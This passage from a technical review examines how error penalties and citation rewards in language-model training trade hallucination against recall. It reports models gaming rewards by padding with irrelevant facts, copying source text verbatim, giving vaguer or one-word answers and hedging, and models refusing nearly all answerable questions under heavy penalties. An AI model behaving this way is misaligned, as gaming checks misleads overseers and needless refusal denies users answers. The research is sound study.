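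Captions lost more detail when the judge gave a single score from 0 to 10. Its instructions called for good coverage of the image but a heavier penalty for hallucinations than for omissions. Hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts. Separate scores for false and missing claims let the designer see this trade-off. Su and colleagues use a simpler safeguard in their peer reviews, penalising text that is too short or too long.

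### Irrelevant facts and copied text

Rewarding a model for making more claims can lead it to add claims that don't answer the question. In Chen and colleagues' early experiments, a model asked about the immigration attorney Leon Wildes named his profession and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. When they added the detail term to precision, both measures of factuality improved, but the win rate fell from 43.5% to 36.9%. They found that the responses contained more general statements that were less relevant to the question.

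The relevance term brought the win rate above 50%. Raising the weight on detail tenfold brought the padding back.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce these gains in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. Their run used a tenth of the original training steps and updated only a small set of added parameters. Precision rose by 1.1 and 2.8 percentage points on two sets of questions, but the number of supported claims fell on both. Because the run was so short, it is weak evidence about what the full method can do.

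They confirmed, though, that answers with more true but irrelevant claims received higher rewards. Such claims appeared in 36% of biographies from the model trained on Chen and colleagues' reward, the lowest share among the methods that gave long answers. The reproduction therefore shows that the reward gives models an incentive to pad, but not that it increased padding.

Another method Amatya and colleagues tested, FAITH, shows that high precision can hide a loss of detail. After training, its biographies contained 0.6 claims on average, compared with 27.6 for the original model, yet it had the highest precision of any method. The researchers attribute its one-word answers to training examples with very short answers and a reward that accepted them. They did not identify a heavy penalty as a cause.

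Copying is another way to make claims that pass a support check. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) describes an insurance model that was penalised during training for statements its source documents did not support. The model began to copy text from the prompt word for word, so the developers added a penalty for sharing too many word sequences with it.

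The finished 32-billion-parameter model had a hallucination rate of 0.6%, compared with 2.8% for Qwen3-32B. The two models also differed in other training, so this gap does not measure the effect of either penalty.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats copying by retrieval-grounded models as a way of gaming rewards for faithfulness to the source. It cites earlier research on AI search engines in which more precise citations were associated with more copying and lower perceived usefulness. Limiting how much source text a model can copy also has a drawback, because exact wording matters in laws, definitions and insurance terms. A designer could exempt marked quotations from the limit, as long as the model cannot earn full reward by quoting everything.

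### Hedging

If a penalty applies only to definite false statements, a model can avoid it by writing that something "may" be true. There is little evidence that citation penalties cause this. In Goyal's experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model used 4.18 hedging phrases per thousand characters before training, 4.05 at its best checkpoint and 4.23 at the end. The smaller model's rate rose from 4.26 to 4.73 and then fell to 4.34.

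These figures do not rule out hedging under other penalties. Goyal's verifier checks only the references, so an invented source incurs the same penalty whether the sentence citing it is cautious or confident. A penalty on unsupported claims creates a stronger incentive to hedge, because a weaker claim needs weaker evidence.

The largest measured increase in hedging comes from a different kind of training, which uses pairs of answers rated by a judge model. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, before and after this training. The share of answers with at least one hedge rose from 79% to 98% on one test, from 77% to 100% on another and from 11% to 55% on a third.

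The paper suggests that the judge favoured cautious wording and that the model learned this preference from it. The training had no explicit error penalty and no citations, so the result does not show what effect a larger λ would have.

The legal model that stopped giving verdicts is no better as evidence, because its reward did not depend on correctness and its answers may have reached the length limit before the verdict.

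*ClaimDiff-RL* treated hedging as a likely way of gaming its reward. Its judge had instructions to count "A or B" as an error when the image clearly showed A. The reward then multiplied each caption's score by

$$e^{-0.1\,\max(0,\;n-n_{\text{free}})}$$

Here $n$ is the number of hedging phrases and $n_{\text{free}}$ is the number allowed without penalty, about one for every 90 words. Two phrases above the allowance reduce the score by 18%, and five reduce it by 39%.

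Adding this factor reduced hedging phrases from 1.75 to 0.89 per hundred words, a little below the free allowance of about 1.1. Hallucinations fell slightly, from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. The comparison does not show that the error penalty caused the hedging, because it does not include the model before reinforcement learning.

Counting hedging phrases can also penalise justified caution. If a retrieved paper reports that a drug "may" reduce pain, an accurate summary needs the same qualification. *ClaimDiff-RL*'s judge accepts uncertain wording when the image is unclear, but its phrase counter cannot make that distinction. A judge for cited answers would have to penalise claims that are either more or less certain than the passages they cite.

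## Tuning the penalty against factual recall

A heavier penalty usually makes a model produce fewer true statements as well as fewer false ones. Developers need to measure true and false statements separately, because a single combined score can rise while the model answers fewer questions.

### Measures to read together

Suppose a model gets $c$ of $N$ questions right and $i$ wrong, and abstains on the rest. Its precision on attempted answers is $c/(c+i)$, and its accuracy over all questions is $c/N$. Refusing difficult questions raises precision, but accuracy falls with every refused question that the model would have got right. A net score of $c-\lambda i$ combines correct and wrong answers, so very different models can have the same score. The figures in this example are invented:

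| Per 100 questions | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 32 |
| Wrong | 30 | 2 |
| Abstained | 10 | 66 |
| Precision on attempted answers | 67% | 94% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 60% | 32% |
| Net score at λ = 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Net score at λ = 3 | −30 | 26 |

At λ = 1 both models score 30, although X gives 28 more correct answers and 28 more wrong ones. A reader cannot tell from the score that Y refuses two-thirds of the questions, or how many of those it could have answered.

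Citation precision and recall need the same treatment. Two models might each make 50 claims that need support. One cites sources for only 10, and all 10 citations are sound. The other cites one source for every claim, and 40 of the citations are sound. If a sound citation earns 1 point and a bad one loses 3, both models score 10, but the first has 100% citation precision and 20% citation recall, while the second has 80% for both.

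Some published measures reward a model for refusing everything. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, report "abstention recall", the number of abstentions divided by abstentions plus wrong answers. A model that never answers gets a perfect score, because the formula does not account for whether the model could have answered correctly.

A single score can also make a poor checker look good. *StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluated programs that look for unsupported steps in a search agent's reasoning. One measure counted a success whenever the checker flagged at least one step of a question the agent got wrong. If a share $w$ of the questions have wrong answers, a checker that flags every step has a precision of $w$ and a recall of 1, so its F1 is $2w/(1+w)$, or 0.91 when 84% of the answers are wrong. One tested checker reached this score by flagging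 nearly everything, but it distinguished faulty steps from sound ones no better than chance.

In longer answers, models omit information rather than refuse. *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a test of coding assistants, deducts more for invented information about a project than for missing information. The four models that hallucinated in the fewest answers still did so in six or seven of 15. Three of those four scored lower overall than some other models, mainly because they left things out. Fifteen questions are too few for a reliable ranking, but separate deductions for invented and missing information show why a model lost points.

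### Current models on a test that penalises errors

AA-Omniscience is a public test of factual recall that counts wrong answers against a model. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without retrieval or citations, and their instructions say that abstaining is better than being wrong. The main score is

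$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{N}$$

This is the net score at λ = 1, with partly correct answers counted as 0. A model that always abstained would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original study. Each of those models attempted at least 42% of the questions.

Jackson and colleagues therefore also publish accuracy and a hallucination rate, defined as $i/(N-c)$. The denominator counts only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, so the rate estimates how often the model guesses when it lacks the answer. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. These figures imply that GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions and Haiku to about 22%. Their index scores are therefore roughly −10 and −6, so Haiku scored higher despite giving fewer than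 half as many correct answers.

Late-2026 models recall more facts but still guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra. These figures come from version 1.1 of the test, which has a revised question set, so they are not directly comparable with the 2025 results.

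Astra's 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. A model that answered half of the questions correctly and had a 59% rate would have got about 30% of all questions wrong. The rate can rise as a model learns more, even if it gives the same number of wrong answers. With 20 wrong answers per hundred questions, the rate is 33% at 40% accuracy and 67% at 70% accuracy.

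Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a far lower rate for Google's model and says it was the lowest among models with at least 45% accuracy. This is a secondary report and needs confirmation. If it is right, a model can know a lot and still guess very little, although we would not know from the figure what training produced that result.

Artificial Analysis (2026) also uses the test in its general ranking of models, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination 5%. Publishing the two results separately lets developers apply different weights if errors do their users more harm.

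### A model for each penalty

The most direct evidence on tuning the penalty λ comes from Reinforced Hesitation, a method that trains a family of models with different penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error. They trained with Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so a larger λ kept its full effect on the advantages. None of the tasks involved retrieval or citations.

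They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on 2,538 other problems from those levels. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the number of correct answers lost for each error avoided, compared with the row above.

| Training λ | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Precision | Correct answers lost per error avoided |
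|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% | 9 |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% | 5 |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% | 8 |

The first point of penalty gave by far the best trade-off, removing almost half of the errors while losing less than one correct answer per hundred questions. Raising λ from 5 to 10 avoided another 2.5 errors per hundred but lost 19 correct answers. That exchange makes sense only if an error does more than about eight times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

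Mohamadi and colleagues then scored every model under every penalty. For example, they also scored a model trained at λ = 1 with a 10-point deduction for each error. The table shows points per hundred questions, with the best score for each penalty in bold.

| Training λ | Error costs 0 | Error costs 1 | Error costs 2 | Error costs 5 | Error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **89.0** | 78.1 | 67.1 | 34.4 | −20.2 |
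| 1 | 88.3 | **81.8** | **75.3** | 55.8 | 23.3 |
| 2 | 86.8 | 80.9 | 74.9 | **57.1** | 27.3 |
| 5 | 84.1 | 78.5 | 72.9 | 56.1 | 28.2 |
| 10 | 64.0 | 61.5 | 59.1 | 51.6 | **39.2** |

At three of the five costs, the model trained with a penalty equal to the cost scored highest. At costs of 2 and 5, a model trained with the next lower penalty did slightly better. These scores come from one answer per problem. Using the averages of 16 sampled answers in the earlier table, the model trained at λ = 1 also comes first at a cost of 5. Differences of about one point are therefore too small to decide between penalties, but choosing from the wrong end of the range lowers the score much more: at a cost of 10, the model trained without a penalty scored 59 points below the one trained at λ = 10.

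In an earlier experiment, Qwen3-1.7B trained on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, with the penalty λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. Without a penalty, it solved about 84% of the puzzles and got most of the rest wrong. At λ = 1, it solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%. At λ = 10, more than 99% of the answers it attempted were correct.

At λ = 20 the model refused every puzzle, so it scored 0 whatever the deduction for errors. The model trained at λ = 10 scored 55.9 points per hundred even when each error lost 20 points. When the deduction was very high, the best training penalty was therefore lower than the deduction itself, and a developer who used the same value for both would have ended up with a model that never answers.

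The run at λ = 10 nearly ended the same way. Around step 80 the model refused 97% of the easier puzzles, but by step 300 it refused only about 10% of them, while still abstaining on more than 95% of the hard ones. A spike in refusals can therefore be temporary. Bottman and Oblomkov stopped their mathematics runs after 100 steps, so some of the near-total refusal they saw at λ = 9.4 might have reversed with more training. But Che and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter models were still refusing after 8,000 steps.

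### Which questions the cautious models refused

A rise in abstention is easier to judge if the developer knows whether the refused questions were too hard. Mohamadi and colleagues checked how the model trained without a penalty had done on the MATH problems that each penalised model refused in at least half of its attempts.

| Training λ | Problems refused | Share the unpenalised model answered correctly |
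|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 33.6% |
| 2 | 200 | 41.4% |
| 5 | 321 | 54.8% |
| 10 | 878 | 75.2% |

The unpenalised model was right on 88.5% of all problems, so the problems that each penalised model refused were harder than average. But at λ = 10, 75.2% of the unpenalised model's answers to the refused problems were right. Refusing them was consistent with the reward, because 75.2% is below the break-even confidence of 91%, but it greatly reduced factual recall. That loss would be worth accepting only if errors were as harmful as the penalty implies.

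### Why the same penalty costs some models more

Even without a penalty, the MATH model learned to answer most problems correctly. Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a less competent model, Qwen3-1.7B, on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The model answered 48% of the questions correctly before penalty training began.

| Training λ | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
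|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 31.9% | 21.9% | 46.2% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 5.2% | 78.9% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 0.9% | 92.8% | 87.0% |

With a penalty of λ = 5, the MATH model answered 82% of questions correctly and the medical model 6%. Scored with that penalty, the medical model earned only 1.6 points per hundred questions more than it would have by refusing them all. At λ = 10, where answering required 91% confidence, it abstained on 99.6% of the questions. None of the medical models had reached 91% precision.

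The pattern was similar on MedQA, whose questions describe patients at length and did not appear in training. Precision rose from 52.5% at λ = 0 to 85.7% at λ = 5, and the share of questions attempted fell from 100% to 5.6%.

Jha and colleagues also used MedMCQA and compared two models. They scored a correct answer 1 and an error −1, and varied the reward for abstaining. The break-even formula converts each abstention reward to a value of λ.

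| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent λ | Granite 2B: correct | Granite 2B: wrong | Granite 2B: abstained | Qwen 4B: correct | Qwen 4B: wrong | Qwen 4B: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 15% | 6% | 78% | 55.7% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48% | 10.3% | 41% |

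At λ = 1, the larger model abstained on 16% of the questions and the smaller one on 78%. Jha and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to rewards for abstention.

Starting accuracy could explain the difference as well as size. With the option to abstain but no further training, about 48% of Granite's attempted answers were correct, just under the 50% needed at λ = 1. Qwen's figure was about 71%, above even the 65% needed at λ = 1.86. The models also come from different families, and the test had only around 100 questions, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

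However, starting accuracy alone does not determine how often a model abstains. Mohamadi and colleagues' medical model also started at 48%, but at λ = 1 it abstained on 46% of the questions rather than 78%. The two studies used different prompts and versions of GRPO.

A model that almost never abstains may not learn to do so from a reward alone. On mathematics problems, untrained Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time, and after training with an abstention reward of −0.25 it never did, because GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues addressed this by first training the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". With an abstention reward of −0.5, it then abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems, got 26% wrong and solved 35%. The untrained model had solved about half when it had no option to abstain.

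### Changing the penalty without retraining

Training a separate model for every λ is expensive, so a developer might prefer to state the penalty in the prompt. This had little effect on the models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested. They gave 11 leading models, all since superseded, a choice between answering and abstaining, and told them they would lose up to 100 points for an error. No model abstained on any of the 1,273 medical questions from MedQA. On harder science questions, the penalty raised GPT-4o's abstention rate from 4.9% to 20.8%.

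Varying the penalty during training helped only slightly. In one MATH run, each prompt stated a λ drawn at random from the five values. The resulting model abstained more when the prompt stated a higher penalty, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. It behaved much like a model trained at the average penalty of 3.6.

A third option is to train the model to report its confidence, as Che and colleagues did, and apply the threshold afterwards. On MATH, this nearly matched the separate models when the penalty for an error was 1 point. At a penalty of 10, the confidence method gave 42.7% correct answers and 2.6% wrong ones, compared with 62.9% and 2.8% for the model trained at λ = 10. The confidence method withheld some correct answers because their reported confidence was just below the 91% threshold.

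Che and colleagues got better results using confidence, but under conditions where a direct penalty had caused collapse. They read the confidence from the model's internal state, whereas the MATH model generated it as text. The choice between the two methods probably depends on how accurate the confidence reports are near the threshold.

### Weights in citation rewards

Question answering has one main trade-off, but a citation reward may have six or more weights. Developers seldom have the resources to vary them all, so the published tests are limited.

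In *MedCaseAgent*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a system that writes medical case reports from clinical notes, images and literature searches. They used GRPO only for the 9-billion-parameter planning model, which chooses what to search for and where to use the evidence. The reward is the sum of six scores, each between 0 and 1. The "evidence" score checks, among other things, whether the cited DOIs are valid. The "source-DOI" score checks whether the model's searches find the published article the test case came from. The system hides that article while writing the report, so this score rewards good searching rather than honest citation.

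Chu and colleagues trained the planner from the same starting checkpoint with five sets of weights:

| Setting | Weight on source DOI | Weight on evidence | Report quality | Average of four measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.20 | 0.20 | 67.23 | 71.68 |
| All six weights equal | 0.17 | 0.17 | 66.47 | 70.93 |
| More weight on retrieval | 0.30 | 0.30 | 66.48 | 70.95 |
| More weight on quality and images | 0.10 | 0.10 | 66.86 | 70.65 |
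| No source-DOI score | 0 | 0.25 | 65.37 | 69.83 |

The four settings that kept the source-DOI score differed by only 1.03 points on average. Removing the score lowered the average by 1.85 points compared with the default. Including it seems to have mattered more than its exact weight, although Chu and colleagues report only one result per setting and do not estimate how much repeated runs would vary.

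The comparison reveals little about penalties for fabrication. None of the six scores is negative, and the weight on evidence never changed independently of the other weights. The average combined four measures (coverage of the clinical facts, image placement, recognition of novel cases and report quality), so a setting that led to more invented references could have gone unnoticed.

Ji and colleagues tuned the weights for a 7-billion-parameter search agent in short pilot runs of 200 iterations, compared with 3,000 for a full run. Their reward gives a point for a correct final answer and adds or subtracts a small amount for each reasoning step, such as +0.20 for a supported step and −0.10 for one with irrelevant evidence. They chose the weights that gave the highest share of supported claims at a fixed level of answer accuracy. Halving or doubling all the step rewards together changed answer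 accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

Ji and colleagues found that a negative reward for every claim that contradicted its evidence made contradictions less frequent, but it had an unexpected effect. The agent made vaguer claims that were harder to check, so fewer claims had support. They therefore gave a bonus of 0.05 for steps in which the checker detected a contradiction, and a further 0.15 if the agent then retracted the claim. A bonus of 0.02 had the same effect as the penalty, while a bonus of 0.10 kept contradictions from declining later in training. They tested each value in only one run. This is more direct evidence than Goyal's experiment provides that an error penalty can encourage vague answers, although it concerns reasoning steps and not citations.

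Over three runs, the chosen weights raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 32.1% to 35.4%, but with identical settings, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 28.1% to 25.4%. A developer who changes the underlying model should therefore expect to tune the reward again.

No study appears to have varied only the weight on fabricated citations across full training runs. Goyal trained with a single penalty of 2, and Liu and colleagues tested several multiples only by re-scoring saved answers. A direct test would start several runs from one checkpoint, change only that weight, and measure fabrication, citation recall and refusals in each. The model would also have to still invent sources often enough to trigger the penalty. Until someone runs this test, advice on the weight has to draw on the question-answering results.

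### A tuning procedure

The following procedure combines findings from separate experiments, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The first step is to compare the harm of an error with the benefit of a correct answer. Suppose a correct, sourced answer saves a lawyer 15 minutes and an invented case wastes an hour. One error then cancels four correct answers, so λ = 4 and the break-even confidence is 80%. The developer should do this calculation separately for fabricated and unsupported citations, because they cause different amounts of harm and the checks for them are not equally reliable. If the reward has several parts, the penalty must also exceed whatever an invented source can gain from the other parts.

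The next step is to measure how often the untrained model is right when it answers, using the same verifier as in training. If the figure is 60%, answering every question at λ = 4 loses 1 point per question on average, and early training will push strongly towards refusal. The accuracy the model can reach during training also matters. At λ = 10, where the threshold is 91%, the MATH and puzzle models refused heavily for a time, then resumed answering many questions. Models trained from the same starting points without a penalty reached 84–89% accuracy. The medical model reached only 50% without a penalty, and at λ = 10 it refused almost every question.

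When accuracy is far below the threshold, the developer can improve the model's answers first or begin with a smaller λ. Before penalty training, Mohamadi and colleagues gave their medical model a short warm-up in which correct answers earned 1, wrong ones 0 and badly formatted ones −1. Accuracy rose from 32.9% to 48.0%, almost entirely because the model learned to finish within the length limit. Zhang and colleagues' search agents also refused much less after imitating successful searches. Raising λ in stages is a reasonable extension, but the closest evidence comes from Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments on bluffing, not abstention.

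At this stage, someone should also check that the untrained model abstains at least occasionally, because otherwise GRPO will have no abstentions to reinforce. They should also read a sample of the answers that the verifier rejected. In Mohamadi and colleagues' MATH runs, 10–21% of the answers marked wrong differed from the reference only in notation. These were at most about 1% of all answers, but the model lost λ points for each one.

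During training, the average reward is not enough, because it can rise while the model stops answering. The log should also show:

- refusals, separately for easy and hard questions;
- precision on attempted answers and accuracy over all questions;
- citations per answer, with citation precision and citation recall;
- how often each penalty actually applies.

A sharp rise in refusals on easy questions deserves attention, but the puzzle run at λ = 10 shows that the developer does not always have to end the experiment. No study offers a rule for how long to wait, but a developer who saves checkpoints regularly can return to the point before the rise.

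The developer should then train several models around the calculated λ, for example at 1, 2, 4 and 8, and score each one at the real error cost of 4. The range should include lower values because a smaller penalty sometimes produced the best model for a given error cost. This is practical for small models. Penalty training for all five medical models took 138 GPU-hours, plus 11.5 for their shared warm-up. Repeating the best settings with different random seeds would show whether a lead of one or two points is real.

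The test set needs both answerable and unanswerable questions. If 30 of 100 questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses exactly those 30 has the same abstention rate as one that refuses 10 of them and 20 answerable ones, but only the second is over-refusing. A developer can make an answerable question unanswerable by removing the supporting passages from the retrieval collection, which also tests whether the model starts inventing sources when its searches fail. The developer can then estimate how many correct answers the penalty has prevented by running the unpenalised model on the questions that the penalised one refused.

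The wording of the abstention option can also affect test results. Artificial Analysis (2026) now uses ten phrasings of the "I don't know" option in one of its multiple-choice tests. With only one phrasing, a model trained on a fixed refusal phrase could appear more or less cautious than it is in ordinary use.

None of these questions should have been used to choose λ or the checkpoint. Mohamadi and colleagues selected their MATH checkpoints on the same problems they reported results for, and they note that a separate test set would be cleaner. Goyal also selected the medical citation model's checkpoint on the questions used for its reported results. The final comparison should list correct, wrong and refused answers alongside the net score, so that readers who weigh errors differently can recalculate it.

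## Rewards that discourage fabrication without a large negative term

A heavy penalty can make a weak model refuse everything, and an error penalty can make a model's claims vaguer, so some designers avoid large negative terms. Che and colleagues train the model to report its confidence and apply the threshold after training, while Shao and colleagues score citations partly by the fraction that are valid. Others change the conditions for earning points. The largest deduction in the designs below is half a point.

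### All-or-nothing rewards

Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) gives a response a reward of 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in it, and 0 otherwise. Only the verifier sees these documents, and the model answers from memory. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports that Binary RAR reduced Qwen3-8B's hallucination by 39.3% in long answers and 54.4% in short ones.

The argument for this reward depends on the KL anchor. Let $a(y)$ be the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$, $v(y)$ the reward of 1 or 0, and $\beta$ the anchor's weight. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the best possible trade-off between reward and anchor is

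$$p(y) = \frac{a(y)\,e^{v(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every error-free answer is multiplied by the same factor, so their relative probabilities do not change. Suppose a model gives a detailed correct answer 30% of the time, a brief correct one 10% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time. At $\beta = 0.2$, the ideal result is 74%, 25% and 1%. The detailed answer is still three times as likely as the brief one.

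A graded reward can change that ratio. VeriScore, the main comparison, measures the share of an answer's claims that search results support. Search results are more likely to cover general claims than specific ones, so a general answer can outscore a specific one even if both are true.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Hallucination, long answers | Hallucination, short answers | Average of ten general tests | AlpacaEval |
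|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 | 54.7 |
| Imitating accurate answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 61.2 | 55.7 |
| Learning from pairs of answers | 53.4% | 57.2% | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 | 53.9 |

On long answers, Binary RAR was only 3.1 points better than VeriScore. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model rates open-ended answers, training with VeriScore lowered the score by 12.5 points, while training with Binary RAR lowered it by 0.8. Mathematics and coding scores changed little under either reward.

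The cost to factual recall was also small. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, going from 8.8 to 8.6. For short answers, the published rates give these results:

| Test | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about famous and obscure subjects) | 20.4% | 18.0% | 71.2% | 26.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 48.8% | 44.2% | 50.0% | 28.3% |

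The model lost about one correct answer for every 18 errors avoided on PopQA, and one for every five on GPQA. When it had to answer every question, it was as accurate as before training, so training had not erased the facts.

### Why the binary reward is a heavy penalty in disguise

In short answers, an admission of uncertainty also earns 1 point, so answering breaks even only when the model is 100% confident of being right. No finite $\lambda$ can set the threshold that high.

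The group of eight answers used earlier to show the effect of large penalties had four correct answers, three abstentions and one fabrication. A binary reward gives each correct answer and abstention an advantage of +0.38 and the fabrication an advantage of −2.65. The advantages approach these same values as $\lambda$ grows.

The anchor can still keep the model answering. Suppose that on a familiar question the model is right 80% of the time, wrong 19% of the time and abstains 1% of the time. Once the errors are removed, about 99% of the remaining responses are correct answers. On a question where the model is wrong 95% of the time and otherwise abstains, only abstentions remain. This would explain why the trained model refused mainly the questions it would have got wrong.

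But the ideal result assumes that training can lower the probability of each wrong answer separately. A model that cannot tell its wrong answers from its right ones may have to abstain more often on both. The anchor's strength therefore matters. The model wrote short, uninformative answers that avoided contradictions at $\beta = 0.001$, but kept its answers informative at $\beta = 0.003$. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* describes the reward as hard to game with vague or short answers, but this seems to hold only if the anchor is strong enough.

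Training with binary rewards may also reduce the variety of correct answers. Dymetman compares two imperfect models in an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One gives valid outputs 93% of the time and keeps nearly the right balance between them. The other gives valid outputs 98% of the time but produces the same one 88% of the time. From his figures, the training objective favours the second model when $\beta$ is below about 0.064. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) similarly argues that standard training with binary rewards tends to concentrate on a few high-reward outputs at the expense of diversity. The general tests for Binary RAR measured skills, so they give only indirect evidence that the variety of correct answers survived.

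The reward also does little to prevent citation errors. Its judge checks whether the retrieved documents contradict a claim, not whether they support it, so a claim that the documents don't mention passes. The judge's instructions count wrong sources as errors, but an invented reference may not contradict anything the search returned. A developer would need to add a separate check of the cited IDs.

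### Credit for citations only when the answer is correct

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) reward search agents for both correct answers and good evidence. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts that the agent must establish. A fact counts only if the agent's final response names the people, places or things involved, the cited pages support the fact, and the fact connects to the final answer through other supported facts. The researchers call the resulting score a citation-aware rubric reward (CaRR).

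Let $R_o$ be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $\hat{R}_r$ be the share of facts established, divided by the highest share in the group. The total reward is

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_o + \alpha\,R_o\,\hat{R}_r$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the value used in the main experiments, a correct answer earns 0.7 with no established facts and 1.0 with the best evidence in the group. A wrong answer earns 0 regardless of how good its citations are.

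The next table shows results for three versions of a 30-billion-parameter agent. Accuracy is the average over four sets of difficult search questions. The citation figures come from questions that all three versions solved, which required establishing an average of 10.1 facts each.

| Training | Accuracy | Pages cited | Facts supported by cited pages | Facts also connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
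| Imitation only | 37.6% | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Plus reward for correct answers | 37.0% | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Plus CaRR | 43.0% | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the agent's evidence worse, because it learned to guess from a few clues without checking the rest. CaRR improved both evidence and accuracy. The gain was larger for a 4-billion-parameter agent, which reached 36.6% accuracy with CaRR and 28.7% with the answer-only reward. At least on these tests, better citation did not reduce recall.

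The condition on correctness was essential. When Zhang, Lv and colleagues also gave wrong answers credit for evidence, the smaller agent's accuracy fell to 27.1%. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong but one has well-supported facts. Without the condition, that answer could earn 0.3 while the others earn 0, so its advantage would be +2.65 and training would strongly reinforce a wrong answer. The condition gives all eight 0, so the group has no effect on training.

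CaRR therefore also cannot teach the agent how to behave when it does not know the answer. An invented source, an honest citation and a refusal all earn 0 if the final answer is missing or wrong. A guess might earn more, so the break-even confidence is 0%, as it is when errors are not penalised. Good citation habits learned on solved questions might carry over to unsolved ones, but the citation figures cannot confirm this because they cover only solved questions.

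One invented web address may leave the reward unchanged, even in a correct answer. The program pools the text of all the cited pages before the judge checks each fact, so a fabricated page adds no text but doesn't reduce the support from the others. CaRR therefore rewards an answer for having enough good evidence, even if some of its citations are bad.

### Teaching answers first and refusals second

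Staged training separates learning to answer from learning to refuse, which can interfere with each other. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) trained models of 4 to 9 billion parameters to answer from supplied documents and cite them. The first stage used 300 questions that were answerable from the documents. The second used 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable.

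Besides points for format, the reward has these terms:

| Situation | Points |
|---|---|
| Statement contains a correct answer | +0.5 |
| Its citation supports it | +0.5 |
| Its citation does not support it | −0.5 |
| Model attempts an answerable question (second stage) | +0.5 |
| Model refuses an unanswerable question (second stage) | About +1 |

Adding a citation to a correct statement earns 0.5 points if the citation is right and loses 0.5 if it is wrong, so it raises the expected reward when the citation is more than 50% likely to be right. This is equivalent to $\lambda = 1$. The reward for refusing depends on whether the documents contain the answer, so a refusal earns nothing on an answerable question, however unsure the model is.

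If the model expects to give one correct, well-cited statement on any answerable question, attempting such a question earns 1.5 points. Refusing then has a higher expected reward than answering only if the documents are more than 60% likely to lack the answer. For a model that would always answer wrongly, the threshold is 33%.

Sim and colleagues compared staged training with joint training, which used only the second stage and so taught answering, citing and refusing together. Staged training gave a better overall score in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. The average improvement was 6.8%, and the refusal score rose most.

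The next table shows results on ExpertQA, which was not used in training. These models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The refusal score averages how well a model refuses unanswerable questions and how well it answers answerable ones. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

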